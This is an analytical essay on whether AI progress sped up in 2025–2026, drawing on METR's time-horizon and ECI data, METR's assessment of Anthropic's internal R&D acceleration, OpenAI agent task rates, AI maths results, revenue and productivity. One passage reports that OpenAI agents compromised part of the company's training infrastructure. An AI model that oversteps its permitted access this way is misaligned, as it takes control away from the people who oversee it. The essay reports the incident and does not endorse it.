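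Most of the increase in task length from GPT-4 to o1 falls in that easy stretch, so AI improved less in those 21 months than a tenfold rise suggests. The later increase falls outside it. Measured by difficulty, progress therefore sped up even more after reasoning models arrived than the table shows, while the two later rows remain roughly comparable.

Curve-fitting doesn't settle what has happened since. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four reasonable curves to the version 1.1 data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Epoch AI got a similar result with its eight curves. METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, but that test only included models up to March 2025.

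Many people expect growth to speed up eventually, reasoning that an AI as general as a person would have no upper limit on the tasks it could do. In a discussion of the 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one author agreed but said the paper didn't forecast this because nobody could say whether each doubling would take 10% or 20% less time than the last. If the next doubling takes four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months at 10% and after 20 months at 20%.

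The best evidence for a steady pace comes from the ECI rather than METR's tasks. The ECI has recently risen by 14 points a year. Five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, so this rate implies 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months, almost exactly METR's figure since 2023. The match isn't independent confirmation, because the conversion rate comes from models that appear on both scales. But the ECI can still measure models that are too good for METR's older tasks, and the top score among public models hadn't started rising faster again by August 2026. Marcus similarly notes that Mythos Preview was close to the ECI's existing trend.

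The horizon data support one faster trend, with a doubling roughly every four months, but are too imprecise to rule out further steepening. More data of the same quality wouldn't soon settle the question. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, a steady four-month doubling gives 64 hours in December. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 70 hours, and if each takes 20% less, it reaches 79. To tell these apart, METR would have to measure a horizon of one and a half to two working weeks to within about a tenth, but its interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours.

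## Has progress sped up again since late 2025, and why?

Public models' scores up to August 2026 fit a pace of progress that rose once, in 2024, and then stayed about the same. But AI companies often use their newest models internally before release, and never release some, so public scores may not show a recent change yet. In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR see its internal records, and METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

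### What METR found at Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. It interviewed about 15 key employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys and counts of how much code people wrote. METR didn't ask to test the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores.

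Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the ECI (the AECI), which also covers unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026. METR could date such models by the day they became available to most Anthropic employees.

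Since October 2025, Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The AECI also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and when METR tried other assumptions, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so this dependence is a more serious weakness than the uncertainty in the scores. With models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

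METR based its overall judgement on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreed. The majority said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 times or 3 times.

Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research had been rising towards a factor of 2. In August, Anthropic said in its public report that the speedup had not yet reached that level. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a private version of the report with a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*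 (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### METR's explanation, and what readers can't check

METR is confident that the speed-up didn't come from training compute growing faster than before. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. That figure is a guess, and Anthropic's researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

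For now, AI mostly helps human researchers. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, though there were signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this either, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

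METR lists reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The acceleration could be smaller than it seems because the AECI focuses on tasks that a program can check, because other causes may explain more of it, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It could be larger because some growth rates had recently risen again, and because the AECI has sometimes understated how much models' practical effects were growing.

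Readers can't weigh most of this for themselves, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

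That is a plausible reason, but it leaves outsiders with an index whose result depends heavily on its assumptions, plus the judgement of people who saw more. METR's judgement deserves some weight, partly because it takes no payment for these assessments, although companies give it access to their models. METR had also thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because new ideas get harder to find and progress depends partly on compute.

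### A one-time jump from bigger models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model far ahead of its predecessors. The title of Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* refers to the size of that gap. Leaked information suggested that the model belonged to a new class, larger than Opus. If so, its score may reflect both ordinary progress and a one-time gain from size, and later models could return to the earlier pace.

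Suppose a company's score normally rises 8 points a year, and a larger model adds a one-time jump of 4 points. Six months after the starting date, the score has risen 8 points instead of 4, so progress seems to be twice as fast as usual. After a year it has risen 12 points instead of 8, or 1.5 times as much, and after two years 20 instead of 16, or 1.25 times as much. The apparent speed-up shrinks because the same 4 extra points are averaged over a longer period.

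It was reasonable to read the results from public models alone as a one-time jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace, as Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The newest unreleased models make that reading less likely. Before METR added them, Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, was about 1.7. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9, whereas a one-time jump should have made it fall.

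The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small next to the uncertainty, and it depends on a few scores that only Anthropic has measured. Companies also watch their own benchmarks closely, so Anthropic may have optimised for the tests in the AECI. Forecasting AI Futures raises this possibility for Mythos Preview. Still, three more models in about four months provide the right kind of test for the jump explanation, and the results fit it poorly.

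The Mythos jump is also weak evidence that AI was already driving progress. At the time, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research. That fits METR's view that AI's share of the acceleration was smaller at first and grew later.

### Catching up

The writer nostalgebraist has suggested instead that each company sped up only once, and that Anthropic was catching up. Suppose one company goes from 7 points a year to 14 in September 2024, and another makes the same change in October 2025. A chart of the second company shows its pace doubling in late 2025, although neither company is moving faster than the first was a year earlier.

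OpenAI's public models fit this pattern. In Epoch AI's data, they gained 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, then about 12.5 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, around the end of June 2026. OpenAI's progress sped up once, when reasoning models arrived, and these scores show no sign of a second speed-up.

METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is also partial evidence for this. With the other companies included, the ratio should be close to 1 if Anthropic had only been catching up, and near 2 if the whole industry had doubled its pace. The comparison is lopsided, though, because METR had recent unreleased models from only one company.

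A ratio also depends on its baseline, and METR says Anthropic's earlier pace may have been unusually low. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic's safety policy has a stricter standard, which compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, so recovery from a slow year shouldn't count. Cotra thinks the evidence in METR's study meets that standard too, though the policy leaves room for judgement about what "sustained" means.

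Catching up probably inflates the figure of 1.9, but it doesn't easily explain why the fast pace continued in 2026. A company can improve quickly by adopting methods its rivals already use, but only until it catches up with them. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on Epoch AI's index in June, and Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training after that. By then Anthropic was no longer behind anyone on this measure, unless rivals had much stronger models that they hadn't released.

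### More money and more people

AI companies have been spending more on almost everything that goes into research, including staff, data and computing power for experiments. METR's finding about training compute rules out only one of these inputs as an explanation for the speed-up. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

However, an input can explain an acceleration on the AECI only if it grows faster than before. If a company triples its spending every year, that can sustain a steady pace of progress.

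Revenue gives a rough idea of how much companies can spend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this apparent acceleration comes from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, because its revenue was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's was growing three- to fourfold.

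A simple example gives almost the same numbers. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and triples it each year, while another starts with revenue of 1 and grows it tenfold each year.

| Year | Slower company | Faster company | Total | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | – |
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 40 | 3.6-fold |
| 2 | 90 | 100 | 190 | 4.8-fold |
| 3 | 270 | 1,000 | 1,270 | 6.7-fold |

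Neither company's growth rate changes. If Anthropic's research budget followed its revenue, its inputs were growing extremely fast but at a steady rate, and this explanation requires the rate to increase. Budgets don't follow revenue exactly, because companies also spend investors' money and can hire in bursts.

Hiring could plausibly explain part of the doubling in late 2025, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much through hiring alone, however many people it added, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work per hour as one.

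### Reinforcement learning from a small base

Companies can increase a small part of their training budget much faster than they can increase the whole. When reasoning models were new, developers spent little on reinforcement learning compared with the rest of training, so they could multiply that spending quickly. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicts that progress will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of the compute.

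Suppose the compute used for reinforcement learning starts at 1% of training compute and grows tenfold every six months, while total training compute grows fourfold a year. Reinforcement learning's share would rise 25-fold a year, reaching 25% after one year and 100% about five months later. After that, its compute could grow no faster than the total, or fourfold a year instead of a hundredfold.

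This explanation fits the speed-up of 2024, but it fits Anthropic's dates less well. The company released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before the change in the AECI. Anthropic may have needed time to build enough training tasks before it could scale up. If so, this is a version of the catching-up explanation with a specific cause.

METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle the matter, because a company can move compute from one kind of training to another without increasing the total any faster. METR did see separate figures for reinforcement learning, but readers don't know what they showed.

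The predicted slowdown hadn't appeared in public scores by August 2026, nearly two years after the first reasoning models. Scaling from a small base could still explain much of the progress up to then, but anyone who expected this scaling to run out within a year or so of o1 was too early.

### Does AI make people faster at their work?

METR's own explanation requires AI to make researchers a lot more productive, but the best-known experiment on this found that AI slowed developers down. In that 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source software projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

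That result is strong evidence about early-2025 tools used by people who already knew their projects thoroughly. AI agents are far better in late 2026, so it is weak evidence about their effect now. It is still a useful warning about self-reports, because the developers were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, and described the trial's problems in a February 2026 update. Unlike in the first trial, the estimates showed developers taking less time with AI, about 18% less for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, though both confidence intervals included no effect.

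By then the design had largely stopped working. Developers had to describe each task in advance and were then randomly assigned to do it with or without AI. As AI agents improved, some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Others didn't submit the tasks they thought AI would help with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made the trial less attractive.

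The remaining tasks were therefore those that developers minded less about doing without AI, which probably biased the result towards a small effect. If AI halves the time needed for some tasks but saves none on the rest, and developers submit only the rest, even a properly randomised trial will show no time saved. Agents also made working time harder to record, since a developer can start several and do something else while they run.

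Surveys don't have that problem, but they again rely on unreliable self-reports. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR doubts the effect was that large.

Anthropic staff have claimed much larger gains. They reported about a fourfold gain in spring 2026, and in informal Slack polls in October they said the most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treats the poll result, which came from emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. METR's May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report had already criticized a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

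*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Redwood Research, defines a true fourfold gain as AI help that is as useful to Anthropic as having its technical staff work at four times normal speed without AI, including in meetings and while thinking. Redwood thought a gain this large was very unlikely with the AI of spring 2026 and guessed, with low confidence, that the true figure was about 1.55 times.

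### What eight times as much code implies

Measuring how much code people produce avoids relying on self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI took off. It added that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

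METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used this figure to argue that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. In a simple version of the argument, a researcher spends half the day coding and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results.

If the two kinds of work were useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, even instant code would at most double the researcher's output. The researcher could spend the whole day on the other work, which would need only twice as much code. So unless most of the code is useless, someone producing eight times as much must be getting some value from having more code per idea.

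A common assumption in economics lets one kind of work partly replace the other:

output = √(code × other work)

With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If useful code only quadrupled, the factor is 2, and if it only doubled, the factor is about 1.4. The conclusion therefore depends on Kwa's assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but AI may well write longer code for the same job.

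Kwa says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person did. One reader of Kwa's note objected that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. That is a good reason not to count every experiment as progress, but the extra experiments can still be useful. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some ideas because each took a day or two to implement.

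### From a faster researcher to a faster company

Even if a researcher really works 12 times faster, the company's models don't improve 12 times faster. An experiment that takes an afternoon to set up instead of a week still has to wait for computing power, and the training run takes as long as it did before. Much of the progress also comes from using more computing power, which faster coding doesn't provide.

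Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backwards to the labour it would require. If better methods and more training compute used to contribute equally, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods must arrive three times as fast to double the total. Finding them takes both labour and compute for experiments. If these matter equally, and experiments get no extra compute, tripling the pace requires nine times as much labour.

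Run forwards, the same simple model gives

overall speed-up = ½ + ½ × √(researcher uplift)

The table applies it to the estimates above.

| Estimate of researcher uplift | Uplift | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Returning developers in METR's second trial | 1.2 | 1.05 |
| Redwood Research's guess for spring 2026 | 1.55 | 1.12 |
| Eight times as much code, by the square-root formula | 2.8 | 1.3 |
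| Anthropic staff, spring 2026 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Needed for a doubling | 9 | 2.0 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 |

Cotra estimates the labour uplift needed at 4 to 9, a range that allows for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it. She then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and keeping up the new pace therefore takes more labour than reaching it did.

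This number is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, which Cotra finds surprising. The match isn't very strong evidence, because the result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. With a weight of 70% instead of 50%, the same tripling of better methods requires about a fivefold uplift, and with 30% it requires a 39-fold one.

The larger difficulty is that the estimates in the table vary widely. If Redwood's guess was right in the spring and AI was responsible for most of a doubling by October, researchers' uplift must have grown severalfold in about half a year. Anthropic's staff did say that their gains had doubled in a few months, and the models they used had improved a great deal. If uplift didn't grow that much, either AI is responsible for less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or the acceleration is closer to 1.3 than to 2. There isn't yet enough public evidence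 to tell which of these explanations is right.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The explanations make different predictions about the next year of scores, provided that nobody deliberately slows down.

| Explanation | What should happen next | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-time jump | Anthropic returns to its old pace | Scores of later models of the same size |
| Catching up | Anthropic settles at its rivals' pace | Unreleased models' scores from other companies |
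| More money and people | The pace follows hiring and spending | Headcount and experiment compute over time |
| Reinforcement learning from a small base | Progress slows as its share of compute levels off | Training compute divided by type |
| AI speeding up research | The pace stays high or rises as internal models improve | Gains in efficiency per researcher and per unit of experiment compute |

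It shouldn't take long to tell a one-time jump from a lasting change. If progress returns to 8 points a year, scores will be 3.5 points lower after six months than if it continues at 15, and 7 points lower after a year. One model's score is typically uncertain by about 2 points, so a few new models should be enough to tell the difference. The later METR update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models, so it can't be used to tell which of the two happened with Anthropic's internal models.

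Scores from OpenAI and Google would be most useful for testing the catching-up explanation. OpenAI's researchers also use AI heavily, so if AI is the main cause, the company's unreleased models should show a second speed-up too. Its public models had not shown one by the end of June. That is slight evidence against the AI explanation, but METR thinks AI's contribution grew during 2026, and the models that would show the speed-up may not have been public yet.

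A company could measure AI's contribution directly by giving a new model to some research teams, chosen at random, a month before the others. It would then compare how much each group improved training efficiency, rather than rely on how fast people felt they were working. The comparison wouldn't be perfect, because teams share ideas and computing power. But nobody would have to give up AI altogether, the requirement that made METR's developers drop out.

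## Does the speed-up show outside tests?

Index points and time horizons come from tests, which AI companies watch closely and which mostly contain tasks that a program can check. If progress has sped up, the effects should also appear outside tests, such as in the daily work of AI researchers, open problems in mathematics, company revenue and national productivity. So far, the evidence from these areas mostly shows that AI is very good at some things or improving fast. People often cite it as proof that progress is accelerating, which is harder to show.

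### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published the most detailed record of how AI agents perform on real work. It used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them and to estimate how long each task would have taken a person. Its September 2026 report leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes and groups with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Its November update gives the share of tasks that agents completed on their own.

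| Task length for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. So at a given success rate, the length of task they could manage had more than doubled in seven months. That is fast, but measurements from only two dates can't show whether progress was accelerating.

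The choice of tasks may explain part of the improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they delegate. This matters because success varies widely by task. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 72% at answering technical questions, but only 29% at building environments for training and testing models and 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

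Suppose researchers split their requests evenly between monitoring and serving code, and the overall success rate is 52%. If they make monitoring 80% of their requests, the rate rises to 68% without any change in the agents. Between January and August, OpenAI saw especially notable growth in technical help and monitoring, which agents do best. But researchers also started delegating longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the success rate, so it isn't clear whether the change in the rate overstates or understates the agents' improvement.

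Agents also needed a lot of help. OpenAI's September report found that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. People still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights.

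OpenAI's version of the ECI shows little sign of a second speed-up. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports growth of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 that Epoch AI has measured on its version since late 2024. The two versions use different benchmarks, and OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's. Even if the two rates were directly comparable, the difference would be only 17%, far less than the doubling that METR found at Anthropic.

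The other companies have released less. Infobae reported that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means the model could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded in October that AI had brought "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research, though it was automating some parts.

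Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind has since partly credited AI that helps to improve AI for the Gemini 4 models' gains and Google's faster releases, in an interview covered by Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. He gave no details or figures, and said much of the improvement came from investments made six or seven months earlier. The safety report gave a rather different account, and it is better evidence because it was at least meant to assess the question.

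### Are real time horizons only minutes long?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used the OpenAI and Google data to argue that the famous charts greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Naam calculated that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting recent index scores into METR's time horizon gives figures 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the real-work horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the charts imply.

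The claim about the level is mostly persuasive, but several things make the gap look larger than it is. The benchmark figure is partly an extrapolation, because 33 times 16 minutes is nearly nine hours and the longest 80% horizon METR had published by May was about three hours. Some critics already thought METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, which would reduce three hours to 18 minutes.

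The two sets of task times may also be based on different kinds of people. Naam notes that an expert might finish some of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. METR timed people with relevant expertise for its 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, so much of that difference probably comes from familiarity with the particular project. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave gaps of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. But OpenAI's September report describes its measure only as the estimated time a human would take. If its AI system's estimates were also for someone new to the project, this correction isn't needed.

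Unclear tasks are a bigger problem. METR writes its tasks so that someone can complete them, but Lee points out that in a real workplace it isn't always clear what needs doing, and the goal may change along the way. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. The size of that adjustment matters a lot at an 80% success rate.

Suppose the model from the earlier example, with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, is given some tasks that are impossible for anyone.

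| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 96 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 15% | 84 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 20% | 72 minutes | None |

With a fifth of the tasks impossible, even a perfect agent could only just reach 80%. Naam says the uncertainty about these adjustments doesn't change the overall conclusions much. That is probably right for a 33-fold gap, but it is less reassuring for a four-month trend, because METR's pace would produce only one doubling in that time.

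The claim about growth matters more for the question of acceleration. If real horizons were 33 times shorter but grew at the same rate, they would run about 20 months behind, since a 33-fold gap is five doublings of four months each. Naam similarly points out that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings, and therefore bases much of the case on slower growth.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. It treats every task in a group as having the group's middle length, about 2.8 hours for the shorter group and 5.7 hours for the longer one, and fits METR's S-shaped curve through the two groups' success rates for each month.

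| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

So the same four numbers can support opposite stories. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely moved. The reason is that agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve. A curve drawn through two points is a flimsy basis for either figure, and the 80% horizon is the flimsier because it lies far outside the range of the data. (It happens to match Naam's 16 minutes, but without Naam's adjustments.)

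Growth is also hard to measure over this period. OpenAI changed its method between its two reports, according to Naam. In July it also shut down part of its training infrastructure after agents had compromised it, then restored it with strict new limits. Teams had to rearrange their work, and some agents may have failed because they had lost access to something they needed. Google published figures for only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

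Naam is therefore right that nobody should expect an agent with a nine-hour benchmark horizon to handle nine-hour jobs at work. But there is much weaker evidence that horizons on real work are growing far more slowly than benchmark horizons.

Code for ordinary software can also pass tests without being usable. METR had maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project, review AI-written code that had passed automated tests, and they rejected many of the changes. Automated tests can check whether code gives the right output, but maintainers also care whether it is readable, fits the rest of the project and is unlikely to cause problems later.

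Maintainers' rejections again lower the estimate of what agents can do, but they don't settle how fast agents are improving. If agents' code passes the tests 30% of the time one year and 60% the next, and maintainers accept half of the passing code in both years, the usable share still doubles from 15% to 30%. Test scores would overstate the rate of improvement only if maintainers were accepting a smaller share of passing code over time.

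### Mathematics without an answer key

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence of a high level of capability. The main results since the summer of 2025 range from school contests to some of the best-known open problems.

| Date | Result | Previously open for |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Contest |
| November 2025 | 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam | Contest |
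| May 2026 | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture | 80 years |
| By September 2026 | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | About 90 years |
| November 2026 | Proof that VP ≠ VNP | Over 45 years |
| November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 167 years |

An internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Paul Erdős's guess about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* credits another internal OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

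On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, both with versions that a computer can check, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described on his blog. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. It means, roughly, that some formulas have no efficient method of calculation even though they look much like others that do. Mathematicians also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how the prime numbers are spread out and had been open since 1859.

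These problems were open, so models couldn't have memorised the answers, and contamination can't explain the results. A benchmark designer also couldn't have made the problems easy by accident. Models went from contest questions that gifted teenagers answer in a few hours to the Riemann hypothesis in 16 months, which is remarkable progress.

The list is harder to turn into a rate because it records successes and leaves out failed attempts. OpenAI described its published scientific case studies with GPT-5 as curated illustrations and "not a systematic sample". Nobody outside the companies knows how many famous problems they have tried and failed to solve with their models, or how much computing power each success took. A company that tries ten times as many problems this year as last may solve more of them even if its model is no better.

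Unreported failures hardly matter for judging the best that AI can do. A system that needs a thousand attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis has still proved it. But those failures matter a lot for judging reliability. Unreliability is unusually easy to tolerate in mathematics because a proof checker can reject 999 bad attempts with little effort, whereas in most jobs a person has to check every attempt.

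A sudden run of solved problems can also come from steady improvement. If the difficulty of 1,000 open problems followed a bell curve, a system three standard deviations below the average problem could solve only one. If it then improved by half a standard deviation every year, it would solve about 5, 17, 44 and 92 more over the next four years. The yearly count would rise 18-fold in three years, even though ability improved at a constant rate, because few of the open problems are easy and many are moderately hard.

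The results arrived sooner than people expected. The median expert on the LEAP panel had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem such as Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis by 2040. Even OpenAI, which had access to its own unreleased models, wrote in November 2025 that it expected modest discoveries by 2026 and more significant ones by 2028, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice*.

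OpenAI's miss is some evidence of acceleration, because the company knew the recent pace better than almost anyone. But it didn't say what pace it was assuming, and "modest" is too vague to calculate how far off it was.

Progress in mathematics may carry over only partly to other fields. Newsroom America explains that reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. Success in mathematics is usually well defined and quick to confirm, so one would expect AI to be furthest ahead there.

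### What revenue can and can't measure

Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, calls revenue one of his favourite benchmarks because it is the hardest to game. Companies don't keep paying for a product just because it scores well on tests. In Todd's figures, the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026, though much of the acceleration came from fast-growing Anthropic making up a larger share of the total.

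The total also leaves out Gemini, because its revenue is hard to separate from the rest of Google's. Todd thinks Gemini's usage has grown faster than OpenAI's and more slowly than Anthropic's. If its revenue has done the same, the case for acceleration would be somewhat stronger.

Anthropic's revenue growth did speed up for a time. Revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, compared with its usual growth of about 1.8-fold a quarter, or tenfold a year. The annualised rate was 81-fold, but annualising makes the speed-up look far more dramatic because it raises one quarter's growth to the fourth power. If revenue had grown 2.5-fold that quarter, the annualised rate would have been 39-fold. Todd doubted that such growth could last, since there wasn't enough computing power to serve the customers.

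Revenue understates AI's usefulness because competition from open models, which anyone can download and run, tends to keep prices well below what the work is worth. The Decoder reports OpenAI's claim that the price of a given amount of intelligence was falling 40-fold a year. At that rate, a customer who wanted only last year's quality could buy 40 times as much of it for the same money, with no increase in revenue.

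In early 2026, however, the cost of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. When computing power is scarce, companies can charge more for the same product. If use doubles while prices rise by 30%, revenue grows to 2.6 times its earlier level, and part of that increase comes from the shortage.

Revenue can also take off when AI's ability is rising steadily, because an agent has to be good enough to be worth checking. Suppose a person hands an agent a three-hour task, spends an hour checking the result and does the whole task themselves if the agent has failed. The average time saved is

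time saved = success rate × task length − checking time

The person loses 19 minutes per task at March's success rate of 23%, but saves 23 minutes at October's 46%. An agent that wasted time in spring was worth paying for by autumn, and if many customers reach that point at about the same time, sales will jump.

The revenue figures show that AI is useful and that its use is growing extremely fast, but they are weak evidence that the technology itself is improving faster than before. Todd, writing in spring 2026, thought it was too early to tell.

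### Why is productivity growth still ordinary?

The wider economy shows no acceleration. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of the range over the previous two years.

This is weaker evidence against fast AI progress than it sounds, because AI is still a small part of the economy. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025. If that grew eightfold during 2026, it would reach about $243 billion, which is less than 1% of an American economy worth over $30 trillion a year. The American share would be smaller still, since many of the customers are abroad. Users may well get more value than they pay for, but ordinary swings in productivity could still hide AI's effect.

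People who accept that the effect is small disagree about why. Some think AI could already do much more, but businesses need years to reorganise around a new technology. Others think AI isn't yet good enough at most real work.

AI use among OpenAI's researchers is some evidence that adoption is slow. They have better access to agents than almost anyone, yet in January 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of them. By mid-August the median had risen to more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October to $2,400. If heavy use took most of a year to spread through the company that builds the agents, it will presumably take longer in a hospital or an insurance office.

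The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of seeing AI as a "normal technology" that spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did. They also think agents' abilities remain limited. For AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions. They then gave agents the same questions, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power.

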